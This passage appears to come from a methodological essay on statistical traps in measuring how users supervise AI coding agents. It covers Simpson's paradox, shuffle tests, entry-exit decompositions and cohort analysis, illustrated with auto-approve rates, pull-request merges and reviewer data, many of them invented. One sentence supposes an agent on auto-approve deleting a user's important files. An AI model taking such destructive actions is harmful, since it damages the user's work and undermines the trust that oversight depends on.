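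This happens because every session has a first answer but only longer sessions have a second, and askers more often accepted answers from people with longer sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all sessions contain one answer, which has a 30% chance of acceptance. The other half contain two, with chances of 40% and then 38%. First answers average 35% and second answers 38%, although the chance falls in every two-answer session. In the real data, more than half of first answers came from one-answer sessions. A chart of how often users interrupt an agent at each turn of a session would have the same flaw, because only long sessions have a tenth turn.

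A program that searches for such cases tried all 110 ordered pairs of eleven variables describing answers and the people who wrote them. It flagged seven pairs, including this one. The program compares the direction of the overall trend with the average direction across groups, weighting all groups equally, whatever their size. A flagged pair therefore does not necessarily show a reversal in every group.

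### The shuffle test

Lerman proposed a test for whether differences between groups could be producing a trend. The test deliberately breaks the link between the outcome and the variable of interest, then checks whether the trend remains.

1. Plot the outcome against the variable, first for all the data together and then for each group.
2. Shuffle the data so that the outcome no longer depends on the variable, but keep the differences between people or groups.
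3. Plot the shuffled data for everyone together. Any trend that remains must come from the mix, because the shuffle has destroyed the link.
4. Split the shuffled data into groups and plot it again. If the groups are homogeneous enough, the trend should now disappear.

If a trend survives in the shuffled total but disappears in the shuffled groups, Simpson's paradox may be present.

The shuffle works only if outcomes stay within their group. Shuffling them across the whole dataset would also erase the differences between groups, and every trend would vanish. In the running example, the analyst could shuffle the auto-approve labels among all new users' sessions from both periods, and separately among all experienced users' sessions. Using the earlier session counts, new users auto-approved 580 of 2,500 sessions and experienced users 430 of 1,000, so after shuffling their rates are about 23.2%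 and 43% in both periods. The total still falls from 33.1% to 27.2%, entirely because the mix of users changed. The real total fell by much less, so behavior within the groups must have been pushing it up.

A trend that remains after shuffling can still reflect individual behavior. One study in Lerman's paper tested whether limited budgets make online shoppers wait between purchases. The longer people had waited, the larger the fraction of their budget they spent on the next item. This trend remained when the researchers shuffled prices, because frequent buyers, who choose cheaper items, account for most of the short waits. But among people who had made exactly five purchases, the trend appeared in the real data and not in the shuffled data. The mix of shoppers and their individual behavior both contributed to the overall trend, and the results still supported the budget explanation.

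On Stack Exchange, by contrast, the upward trend survived in the shuffled total while the trends within sessions of equal length largely disappeared, so the mix alone could produce the apparent improvement. If a trend also remains inside the shuffled groups, the groups are still too mixed and the analyst needs a better way to divide them. If the shuffled total shows no trend, this rules out only the differences that the shuffle preserved as a cause. The test also can't explain a change inside the groups. It would give the same result whether users had grown more trusting or a new model had made trust more reasonable.

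### When the split figures mislead

Lerman recommended analyzing the groups separately once the test confirms the paradox, since trends in the groups are more likely to describe individuals. This is common advice, and it works for Reddit. Pearl's objection is that the numbers alone can't determine which figure is right. He gave this example of recovery rates among 80 patients:

| | Took the drug | Did not take the drug |
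|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| All patients | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

The drug appears to help patients overall but to harm both men and women when each group is analyzed separately. The separate figures are the correct ones in this case, because men recovered more often than women with or without the drug and were also more likely to take it.

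The same numbers could instead describe patients grouped by whether their blood pressure was low or high after treatment, with a drug that works partly by lowering blood pressure. Of the 40 treated patients, 30 ended up with low blood pressure, compared with 10 of the 40 untreated. Comparing only patients with the same blood pressure leaves out this benefit and counts only the drug's other, harmful effects. If nothing else influenced both who took the drug and who recovered, the combined figures are right and the drug helps.

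Under Pearl's back-door criterion, an analyst should split by a variable if the treatment does not affect it and splitting removes every link between treatment and outcome that isn't an effect of the treatment. A variable measured before the treatment can still be the wrong one to split by. If two unrelated causes both influence it, splitting by it creates an association between them.

In one of the seven pairs that Alipourfard and colleagues flagged, people who had written more answers on Stack Exchange were more likely to have their next one accepted, but among people with the same reputation score, those who had written more were less likely to. People earn reputation largely by writing good answers, so someone who needed 500 answers to reach a score that another person reached with 50 was probably writing weaker answers all along. Splitting the data by reputation helps identify skilled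 users, but it doesn't show that practice makes anyone worse.

Tenure groups can cause similar trouble, because the passage of time moves users from one group to the other. Read the running example backward, so that new users go from 80% of sessions to 50%. Their auto-approve rate falls from 24% to 20% and experienced users' rate falls from 46% to 40%, while the total rises from 28.4% to 30%. Suppose that nobody has joined or left, and that the same 100 users each run the same number of sessions in both periods:

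| | Users | Auto-approve, before | Auto-approve, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still under 50 sessions | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| Passed 50 sessions | 30 | 30.7% | 36% |
| Already over 50 sessions | 20 | 46% | 46% |
| All users | 100 | 28.4% | 30% |

No user in this table auto-approves less than before. The 30 users who passed the threshold had been above the average for new users and are now below the average for experienced users, so their move lowered both averages. An analyst who relied on the split figures would wrongly report that users were auto-approving less.

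Splitting the data further doesn't guarantee the right answer either. Pearl described a chain of variables in which each additional split reverses the association again, and the correct answer alternates between the finer and the coarser figures. He also cited a theorem that an action that raises a rate in every group must raise it overall, provided that it doesn't change the groups' relative sizes. A popular model release changes those sizes by bringing in beginners, so the theorem doesn't apply.

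All of this concerns questions about causes. If a company only wants to know what fraction of sessions run without step-by-step approval, the total is the right figure.

### Looking for a reversal in agent data

The clearest published reversal involving AI agents concerns pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. In *Beyond Simpson's Paradox*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents, comparing those whose commits credited a co-author, usually a human, with those whose commits did not.

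| Agent | Share with a co-author | Merged, with a co-author | Merged, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% |
| Cursor | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% |
| Devin | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% |
| Claude Code | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% |
| All agents | 32.0% | 53.8% | 79.8% |

Overall, human involvement seems to lower the chance of a merge by 26 points, but for four of the five agents it seems to raise it. The exception is Codex, for which it seems to lower the chance by 4.4 points, although that gap could be noise. Codex supplied 65% of the pull requests, had a high merge rate and almost never credited a co-author.

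The figures for individual agents were not robust either. Comparing pull requests within the same project reduced Devin's gap from 33.5 points to 1.6. More than half of Copilot's pull requests without a co-author were unfinished drafts, and its gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 4.8 points when Yu and colleagues kept only pull requests with several commits. That comparison included only 38 pull requests without a co-author, too few to detect an effect much smaller than 22 points. It may also violate Pearl's rule, because the number of commits can be a result of human involvement. A human who edits the agent's work often adds commits.

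This compares two kinds of pull request. No reversal over time has been found in the published data on agents, though several trends are detailed enough for a partial check.

In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that the acceptance rate of Devin's pull requests rose from about 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, while new features' share of its work grew by 9.8 points. Across all agents, maintainers accepted features less often than documentation (66.1% against 82.1%), so Pinna and colleagues suggested that the trend may understate Devin's improvement. But even if features had replaced routine chores, the most readily accepted kind of work at 84.0%, the shift would have lowered the acceptance rate by less than 2 points. It could also have raised the rate if features had replaced bug fixes, since maintainers accepted only 45.6% of Devin's bug fixes, compared with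 61.6% of its pull requests overall.

Human reviewers of agents' code show no reversal. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's reviews, the approval rate across all reviews rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the average of the reviewers' individual approval rates rose from 30.5% to 36.6%.

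The chat assistant Claude.ai is a more promising candidate. In its Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations, and the education needed to write the average prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years. Within the February sample, longer-standing users had fewer personal conversations and wrote more sophisticated prompts. Newcomers could therefore have produced both trends while longer-standing users moved the other way.

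A reversal is unlikely for personal use because the difference between newer and older users is too small. Personal use accounted for 44% of conversations among the newest users and 38% among people who had signed up a year earlier. If that 6-point gap also held in November, newcomers could have produced the whole 7-point rise only if users' average tenure had fallen by about 14 months in three months. Personal use must also have grown among users of similar tenure, perhaps because students on winter break brought less coursework. A reversal is possible for education, where the gap is almost a full year of education per year of tenure, so a fall of about four months in average tenure would be enough. However, Anthropic did not publish the average tenure or a breakdown by tenure for November.

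Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code has a similar gap. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the increases were 43% for building software, 34% for operating it and 32% for fixing it. These three kinds of work make up about two thirds of sessions, yet the overall average rose less than any of them. Either the remaining kinds of work gained less, or sessions shifted toward less valuable work.

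To reveal a reversal in auto-approval, a company would only need to publish each group's auto-approve rate and share of sessions for at least two periods, with the groups defined the same way each time. Outsiders could also judge the uncertainty if they had the number of users in each group. Anthropic's curve of auto-approve rates by experience omits the shares and combines several months of data.

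Outside researchers could already run such a check on the public session logs of *SWE-chat*. Baumann and colleagues found that sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code grew from under 20% of all sessions to over 50% within eight months. Splitting that trend by when each developer first appeared in the logs would show whether individual developers gave more of their coding to the agent or new developers worked that way from the start.

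## Following the same users as others join and leave

A tenure group can keep the same label while the people in it change. In the running example, new users' auto-approve rate rises from 20% to 24%. New users may have become more trusting, or a different set of people may have signed up. A company that can recognize accounts across periods can instead sort its users into stayers (present in both periods), entrants (present only in the later one), and leavers (present only in the earlier one).

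### The split into stayers, entrants and leavers

Economists worked out this split for factories and firms. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, treated an industry's productivity as the share-weighted sum of its plants' productivity. That sum can grow because plants improve or because production moves between plants, including when plants open or close. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, derived the version that best suits usage data.

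Let $S$, $E$ and $L$ stand for stayers, entrants and leavers. Every session in the first period belongs to a stayer or a leaver, and every session in the second belongs to a stayer or an entrant. The two aggregates are therefore

$$R_0 = r_{S0} + s_{L0}\,(r_{L0} - r_{S0}), \qquad R_1 = r_{S1} + s_{E1}\,(r_{E1} - r_{S1}).$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$R_1 - R_0 = \underbrace{(r_{S1} - r_{S0})}_{\text{stayers}} + \underbrace{s_{E1}\,(r_{E1} - r_{S1})}_{\text{entrants}} + \underbrace{s_{L0}\,(r_{S0} - r_{L0})}_{\text{leavers}}.$$

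Unlike Kitagawa's formula, this one uses people's rates only from periods when they were present. Entrants lower the aggregate if their rate is below the stayers' rate in the same period, and leavers raise it if their rate was below the stayers' rate before they left.

The running example can be filled in with invented numbers that leave its totals and group rates unchanged:

| | Sessions, before | Auto-approve, before | Sessions, after | Auto-approve, after |
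|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced stayers | 500 | 40% | 500 | 46% |
| Newer stayers | 300 | 20% | 125 | 24% |
| Leavers | 200 | 20% | – | – |
| Entrants | – | – | 1,875 | 24% |
| All users | 1,000 | 30% | 2,500 | 28.4% |

Together, the stayers auto-approved 32.5% of their earlier sessions and 41.6% of their later ones, a rise of 9.1 points. Entrants ran 75% of the later sessions at a rate 17.6 points below the stayers', which lowered the overall rate by 13.2 points. Leavers ran 20% of the earlier sessions at a rate 12.5 points below the stayers', so their departure raised the overall rate by 2.5 points. These three effects add up to the overall change of −1.6 points seen earlier.

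The result depends on how the company defines the two periods. With one-week periods, someone who uses the agent every other week is a leaver in one comparison and an entrant in the next. Longer periods reduce this problem. A longer gap between the periods leaves fewer stayers to compare. In the studies of US manufacturing that Foster and colleagues reviewed, plant openings and closures accounted for 15–20% of job creation and destruction from one year to the next, and for about 40% over five years. Coding agents have grown far faster, so at most a sixth of Codex's weekly users in June 2026 could have been stayers from February.

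### When heavy users run more of the sessions

The stayers' overall rate rose by 9.1 points, although experienced stayers' rate rose by only 6 points and newer stayers' by 4. The rest of the increase comes from a shift in who runs the sessions. Newer stayers went from 300 sessions to 125, so experienced stayers' share of the stayers' sessions grew from 62.5% to 80%. Following the same people removes the effect of arrivals and departures, but it doesn't hold each person's share of usage fixed.

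Melitz and Polanec separate the two with a formula that the economists Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes published in 1996. If $n$ stayers each have a rate $r_{it}$ and a share $w_{it}$ of the stayers' sessions, then

$$r_{St} = \bar r_{St} + \sum_i \left(w_{it} - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)(r_{it} - \bar r_{St}),$$

where $\bar r_{St}$ is the plain average, in which every user counts once. The sum is positive when heavy users have above-average rates. Suppose there are 50 stayers, 25 experienced and 25 newer. The plain average rises from 30% to 35%, which accounts for 5.0 of the 9.1 points. The remaining 4.1 come from a stronger link between heavy use and auto-approval.

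That link can strengthen even if everyone's share of sessions stays fixed, because heavy users may change their behavior more than light users do. Kitagawa's formula, with each stayer as a separate group, isolates the shift in shares. It attributes 5.4 points to changed behavior and 3.7 to experienced stayers' growing share of sessions. The plain average is better for measuring how a company's typical user has changed, while Kitagawa's split is better for explaining why more of its stayers' sessions run without approval.

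### What to compare entrants with

Foster and colleagues used a different formula, which compares all three groups with the first-period aggregate, $R_0$. For the same data, the two methods give very different answers:

| | Stayers | Entrants | Leavers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melitz and Polanec | +9.1 | −13.2 | +2.5 | −1.6 |
| Foster and colleagues | +0.9 | −4.5 | +2.0 | −1.6 |

Melitz and Polanec used a simple case to argue against a single benchmark. Suppose every existing user's auto-approve rate rises from 30% to 36%, and newcomers with the same 36% rate run half of the later sessions. The aggregate would have risen by 6 points without the newcomers, so their arrival made no difference to it. But the older formula attributes half of the rise to them, because it compares their 36% with the earlier period's 30%.

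Melitz and Polanec found the same problem in data on Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, when productivity was growing quickly. New firms had lower labor productivity than surviving firms in the same year, yet under the older formulas, their entry appeared to raise aggregate productivity over the five years. They put the distortion at up to 10 percentage points of aggregate productivity growth.

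The stayer term measures how much the aggregate would have changed if nobody had joined or left, assuming the stayers would have behaved the same way. In the example, the stayers' +9.1 describes people who run only a quarter of the later sessions, so it shows whether existing users changed but gives little information about what most sessions now look like.

### Who remains after others quit

Departures can create a trend even if no one joins the group or changes their behavior. In *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, Vaupel and Yashin (1985) showed that when the people at highest risk leave a group first, the group's average risk can change very differently from any individual's. One of their examples, according to AcaWiki's summary of the article, is released prisoners. The reoffending rate among those who have not yet reoffended falls over time, but this doesn't prove that any of them is becoming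 less likely to reoffend.

Two groups with constant risks can produce the fall. Suppose that out of 1,000 released prisoners, 500 have a 50% chance of reoffending each year and 500 have a 10% chance. In the first year, 300 reoffend, or 30%. The 700 who remain include only 250 from the high-risk group, so the rate in the second year is 24.3%. It drops to 19.4% in the third year and keeps falling toward 10%, although no individual's risk has changed.

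The leavers' term in the formula measures this effect between two periods. If nobody had joined the coding agent and nobody had changed their behavior, the departure of users with a 20% auto-approve rate would have raised the aggregate from 30% to 32.5%. An analyst who looked only at the remaining users' later sessions might mistake this rise for growing trust. Curves of behavior by experience can mislead in the same way, since only users who stay reach high session counts.

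Comparing stayers with their own earlier behavior avoids that mistake, but the stayers may have changed differently from how the leavers would have if they had stayed. Someone whose agent deletes important files while on auto-approve might turn the setting off or quit. If such people quit, the stayers' figures won't include their loss of trust.

In the worst case, the leavers would have stopped using auto-approve entirely if they had stayed. If all the original users had also kept their original number of sessions, the stayers would contribute 230 and 72 auto-approved sessions and the leavers none, for a rate of 30.2%. So in this example, the original users as a whole became at least slightly more willing to auto-approve, whatever the leavers would have done. With more leavers or a smaller change among stayers, the direction of the overall change would be uncertain.

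### Repeat reviewers of agents' code

*Habituation at the Gate*, published in June 2026, is the most detailed study so far that follows the same people as they work with agents' output. Yu and colleagues examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. They compared the earlier and later parts of each person's record and found that approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Arrivals and departures can't have produced this rise, because every reviewer appears in both parts of the comparison.

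Little of the rise in approval is due to heavy reviewers either, since the rise is almost as large when every reviewer counts equally. Approval rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28% and did not change for the rest.

The study's headline figure is larger, a rise of 14.5 points. It comes from pooling all the reviews, ordering them by each reviewer's count of reviews so far, and dividing them into ten parts:

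| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved (%) | 27.9 | 27.1 | 30.0 | 28.1 | 33.3 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 42.4 |

Yu and colleagues do not make clear whether they used the raw review number or each review's relative position in the reviewer's record. With raw numbers, the mix of reviewers would change a great deal from the first part to the last. The first three parts would cover about the first eight reviews by each reviewer, and approval rises by only about 2 points across them. Half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so they would not appear in the last four parts. Part of the 14.5-point rise could then be due only to heavy reviewers having been more lenient from the start.

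With relative positions, each person's reviews would be spread across all ten parts, so the mix of reviewers would hardly change. The table fits this reading fairly well. The first five parts average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, close to the two figures in the paired comparison. A steady rise that produced a 6.7-point gap between halves would produce a gap of about 12 points between the first and last tenths. So most of the difference between the two headline numbers probably comes from comparing tenths instead of halves. Heavy reviewers may still account for some of it, so 6.7 points is the safer figure.

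Reviewers gain experience over time, so Yu and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. For each reviewer, they fitted a logistic regression that models the odds of approval from the review number and the date. Experience had a positive effect for 65% of reviewers, and the date had one for 46%. They concluded that experience drove the trend.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. Each person's review number and date rise together, so their effects can be separated only through changes in the person's pace of reviewing, and the median reviewer had just 17 reviews. The average coefficients were +0.11 for experience and −0.007 for date, apparently per review and per day, respectively. If so, 16 more reviews would raise a 30% chance of approval to about 71%, while 100 days would cut the odds in half. Both effects are implausibly large compared with the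 observed trend, which suggests that the individual estimates are unstable. The regressions also leave out 57 people whose reviews couldn't be used to estimate the effects, 52 of whom had never approved a pull request.

Yu and colleagues tested whether reviewers had become more lenient toward all code by collecting 11,415 reviews of humans' pull requests in the same projects. General leniency would have raised the approval rates for both agents and humans, but only the agents' rate rose. It went from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while the humans' rate fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

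However, this comparison does not follow individuals. Although 728 people reviewed both kinds of code, only 26 had enough reviews of agents' code in both periods for a paired test. The monthly figures could change because different reviewers were active, or because the human pull requests became harder to approve.

Even if individual reviewers did approve more over time, the reason is unclear. All four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. They favored habituation, in which reviewers stop looking closely after many good experiences, partly because comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between the first and last tenths. People whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points also wrote about half a comment less per review. But better code would also lead reviewers to approve more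 and comment less, because they would find fewer problems.

The 400 reviewers are also a selected group. They were 16% of the people who had reviewed agents' code in the dataset, though they wrote about two thirds of the reviews. The group excludes anyone who disliked the agents' work and stopped reviewing it before a tenth review.

### SWE-chat as a growing sample

The *SWE-chat* logs have the opposite problem, because new people keep joining the sample. Between the first release in April 2026 and the September version, the logs grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 68.8% as users of other agents joined. The share from one repository, owned by the company behind the logging tool, fell from just under 20% of all sessions to about 16%.

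Baumann and colleagues found that the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code rose from under 20% in February to over 40% by the first release and over 50% by the September version. Newcomers may have driven the first part of the rise, since it came just after the logging tool's public launch on February 10, when developers were quickly adopting it. Newcomers could also account for all of the later rise. If the original repositories were still in the later sample, at least 71% of its repositories were new. If these also supplied 71% of recent sessions and the older repositories stayed at 40%, the new ones would need a rate of about 54% to bring the total to 50%. That rate is plausible for people who took up coding agents later, when the models were better.

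The share of turns that users interrupted stayed fairly stable from January to September, but individual developers may have changed how often they interrupted. Similarly, the median turn length can stay flat while some users' turns get longer.

A mixed-effects model can help adjust for a changing sample. This type of regression estimates a common trend while giving each user or repository a separate starting level. Baumann and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 from such a model but don't specify what it groups by or adjusts for. If it groups sessions by repository, a new developer joining an existing project can still look like a change in behavior. If it groups them by user, the result depends on how the model handles differences between users.

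A fixed-effects model estimates a separate level for each user, so it compares each user only with themselves. Someone who appears at a single point in time contributes nothing to the estimated trend. In *SWE-chat*, 22% of the 589 users had only one session, so about 130 people would drop out of the estimate.

Random-effects models, including most mixed-effects models, treat users' levels as draws from a common distribution. They normally assume that a user's level is unrelated to when the user appears. Under this assumption, they can also compare different users with each other, and so use data from people who appear only once. When newcomers differ from earlier users, the assumption is false and the models count part of the difference as a trend.

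Suppose earlier users always auto-approve 40% of sessions and newcomers always auto-approve 20%. If nobody leaves and the second period has as many newcomers as earlier users, the raw rate falls from 40% to 30%, even though no user's behavior has changed.

| Estimate of the change | One session per user per period | Ten sessions per user per period |
|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | −10 points | −10 points |
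| Random effects | −5 points | −0.9 points |
| Fixed effects | 0 | 0 |

The random-effects figures assume a correlation of 0.5 between two sessions by the same user. In this setup, the estimate equals the raw change times $1 - c$, where $c$ is the correlation between a user's average rates in the two periods. With one session per period, $c$ is 0.5. With ten, chance affects each user's average much less, so $c$ rises to 0.91 and the model attributes most of the raw change to differences between users.

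An analyst can reduce the problem by adding the average date of each user's sessions as a variable. This controls for differences between early and late arrivals, so the estimated trend comes from changes within users, as it does with fixed effects. Both methods therefore describe only people who stayed long enough to be compared with themselves, not the newcomers who may run most of the sessions.

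### Anthropic's own staff

A company's employees are a more stable population than the customers of a fast-growing product. Anthropic reported that in its internal use of Claude Code, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged both how complex each task was and whether it succeeded.

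Anthropic did not say that it followed the same employees, but the entrants' term limits how much of the fall hiring could explain. If existing staff had kept intervening 5.4 times per session and new staff had never intervened, new staff would have had to run 39% of the December sessions to bring the average down to 3.3. If new staff had intervened twice per session, that share would have had to be 62%. Unless internal use spread very quickly to new people, or the employees who intervened most stopped using the agent, at least some of the fall must have come from existing staff intervening less.

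That still doesn't show that they had grown more trusting, because a better model needs fewer corrections and shorter sessions leave fewer occasions to intervene. Employees of the company that builds the agent also don't represent the public well, since they can ask its developers for help and may know its weaknesses better than customers do.

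## Tenure, signup cohort and calendar time

Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's employees gained four months of practice with Claude Code, and the models they used also improved. Following the same people can't separate these two influences, because everyone gains experience over the same months that the models improve. Comparing people who joined at different times separates them only partly.

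### Reading a cohort table

A cohort table has one row for each signup month and one column for each month of tenure. The cells in this invented example show the share of sessions on auto-approve:

| Signup month | First month | Second month | Third month | Fourth month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 24% | 28% | 32% |
| February | 21% | 25% | 29% | – |
| March | 22% | 26% | – | – |
| April | 23% | – | – | – |

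Each row shows one cohort as it gains experience, and each column shows different cohorts at the same tenure. Each diagonal from lower left to upper right is one calendar month. April's figures, for example, are 23%, 26%, 29% and 32%.

The overall rate for a month is the average along that month's diagonal, weighted by sessions. Suppose each cohort runs the same number of sessions every month, and twice as many as the cohort before it. The overall rate then goes from 20% in January to 22%, 23.7% and 25.2% over the next three months. It rises by about 1.7 points a month, while every cohort's rate rises by 4 points.

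Wide signup cohorts can distort trends plotted by calendar month. When Barbosa and colleagues plotted yearly cohorts of Reddit users this way, the average number of posts per user seemed to climb steeply during each cohort's first year. A yearly cohort keeps gaining members until December, so its early months mix people with different tenures. Measuring time from each user's first post smoothed out the climb. In a table of cohorts by tenure, an analyst should also leave a cell blank until every member of the cohort has had time to reach that tenure, because otherwise the cell covers only the people who joined early in the period.

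### Why three trends can't be separated

Demographers face the same problem with age, and call their approach age-period-cohort analysis. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* defines age effects as changes that come with growing older, period effects as changes that come with calendar time, and cohort effects as differences between generations that neither age nor period explains. For a software product, tenure replaces age and signup date replaces birth date.

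The difficulty is that the date is always the signup date plus the tenure. Let $t$ be a user's tenure, $c$ the signup month and $d = c + t$ the month of use. If all three have straight-line effects, the auto-approve rate is

$$r = \mu + \alpha t + \pi d + \gamma c,$$

where $\alpha$, $\pi$ and $\gamma$ are the effects of one more month of tenure, one month later on the calendar, and signing up one month later. Substituting $c + t$ for $d$ gives

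$$r = \mu + (\alpha + \pi)\,t + (\pi + \gamma)\,c.$$

The table therefore gives only two equations for the three slopes, which isn't enough to determine them. Rates rise by 4 points per step along a row, so $\alpha + \pi = 4$, and by 1 point per step down a column, so $\pi + \gamma = 1$. As *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* explains, an analyst can add any number to the tenure and cohort slopes and subtract it from the date slope without changing the fit.

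The table could reflect users learning to trust the agent, with each month of experience adding 4 points, each new cohort starting out 1 point more trusting than the last, and the date having no effect. It could also reflect better models adding 4 points a month for everyone, with experience having no effect and each new cohort being 3 points more cautious than the one before. For the February cohort in its third month, April, the learning explanation gives 20 + 8 + 1 = 29%, and the better-models explanation gives 20 + 12 − 3 = 29%.

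If the company stopped changing its models and product in May, existing users' auto-approval rates would keep rising under the learning explanation but stop rising under the better-models explanation. More months of data can't distinguish the two explanations as long as the trends stay straight, because both predict the same numbers for every new cell.

A snapshot of a single month is even less informative. It follows a diagonal, along which the rate rises by $\alpha - \gamma = 3$ points for each month of tenure. The true effect of experience is 4 points in the learning story, which the snapshot understates, and zero in the better-models story.

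### What each remedy assumes

The simplest remedy is to leave one of the three variables out of the model. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* points out that this assumes the missing variable has no effect. All of the following solutions fit the table perfectly:

| Assumption | Month of tenure | Calendar month | Later signup month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date has no effect | +4 | 0 | +1 |
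| Tenure has no effect | 0 | +4 | −3 |
| Signup month has no effect | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| Slopes are as small as possible overall | +2.3 | +1.7 | −0.7 |

*The unrealized potential*, a review of cohort analysis, describes models that make a seemingly much weaker assumption, requiring only that two adjacent groups have the same effect. In the example, assuming that the January and February cohorts are alike forces the whole cohort trend to zero, and assuming that users' second month is like their first does the same to the tenure trend. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) recommends choosing such constraints on theoretical grounds, since they change the estimates. The choice can decide a study's conclusion. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* cites an analysis of autism by Keyes whose method, according to a critic, could as easily have supported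 the opposite conclusion.

Automatic methods also choose a solution, but the choice is harder to see. Regularization, for example, favors small effects. The last row of the table shows the solution with the smallest sum of squared slopes, but the data give no evidence that smaller slopes are more likely to be correct. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) tested Bayesian regularization on simulated data and found that it gave biased answers.

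Bounds reflect the uncertainty better. Fosse and Winship developed a method that starts with every combination of slopes that fits the data, and the analyst then rules out those that seem implausible. *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones* calls this method the current state of the art. *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) ruled out combinations by assuming that digital exclusion rises with age, falls over time and is lower in later-born generations.

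For the coding agent, if neither experience nor better models make people auto-approve less, the effect of tenure could be anywhere from 0 to 4 points a month. If later signups are also at least as trusting as earlier ones, the range narrows to 3–4 points, so most of the rise within each cohort must come from experience. If later signups are instead no more trusting than earlier ones, the range is 0–3 points, and experience may not matter at all. The size of the tenure effect therefore depends on what kind of people are joining, which a company could investigate by asking every new user the same questions about their background at signup.

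Outside information of that sort can also replace one of the variables. The mechanism-based approach does this by measuring the channels through which the variable acts. For example, if the date matters only through the model version and the product's settings, an analyst can use those instead of the date. Models change in jumps, so they don't rise at the same steady rate as tenure. This approach assumes that the list of channels is complete, but news coverage or advice from colleagues could also make people more trusting over time.

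The last remedy is to stop estimating the straight-line trends and study only the bends and jumps. *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) notes that statisticians have known since at least 1983 that the data can identify these without further constraints. Suppose a model released in March had raised everyone's rate by 5 extra points. The January cohort would have gone from 24% to 33% between February and March, and the February cohort from 21% to 30%. Both would have jumped 9 points in the same month despite their different tenures, which would suggest that the jump was tied to the date.

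The Reddit data contain a bend of this kind. Between 2011 and 2012, average comment length rose by 6–13 in every existing cohort. Over the following year, it rose by no more than 4 in any of them. The slowdown came at the same time for people who had been on the site for one year and for five, so something about the date probably caused it. But the slowdown doesn't show how much of the long-run rise came from experience.

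All of these remedies also assume that the three effects add up, so that cohorts follow parallel paths. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) argues that this is a conceptual error, because a cohort effect is largely an interaction between age and period, meaning that the same events affect people differently depending on their age at the time.

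OpenAI's staff may be an example of groups whose adoption paths are not parallel. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers had moved more than half of their AI use from ChatGPT to Codex by January 2026, while legal and recruiting staff had barely begun. The later adopters' share then rose from about 20% to 75% in roughly a month in the spring, a faster transition than the engineers had made. The company was running training sessions at the time, and Codex had improved. A model that assumes parallel paths would miss this difference in speed.

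### Claude Code's curves by experience

Anthropic plotted how Claude Code users supervise the agent against the number of sessions they had run. The use of full auto-approve rises gradually from about 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rise from 5% of turns at around 10 sessions to around 9% among users with more sessions. Anthropic interpreted both increases as part of a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in, since someone who approves each action in advance rarely needs to interrupt.

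Measuring tenure in sessions partly avoids the identification problem, since two people who joined on the same day can have run 50 and 500 sessions by the same date. But the person with 500 sessions is a heavier user, so a curve plotted against session count partly compares heavy users with light ones.

This concern is especially serious here because the data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study 152 days later. Someone who joined at the start would have needed about five sessions a day, including weekends and holidays, to reach 750, and someone who joined in mid-November would have needed about eight. A person who ran one session every weekday would have reached only about 110.

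A curve like Anthropic's could therefore appear even if no user's behavior changed. Suppose that everyone joined at the start, and that 90% of users run one session each weekday and auto-approve 18% of their sessions. The other 10% run seven sessions each weekday and auto-approve 42%. Neither group's rate changes over time. Across everyone's first 50 sessions, the auto-approve rate is 20.4%. Beyond about 110 sessions, only the heavy users have data, and the rate is 42%. With more varied users, the rise would be gradual, as it is in the real data. The interruption curve could have the same explanation if heavy users are mostly professional developers who watch the agent closely.

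The date could also contribute. A user could run a first session at any point in the window but a 750th only toward the end, when newer models were available.

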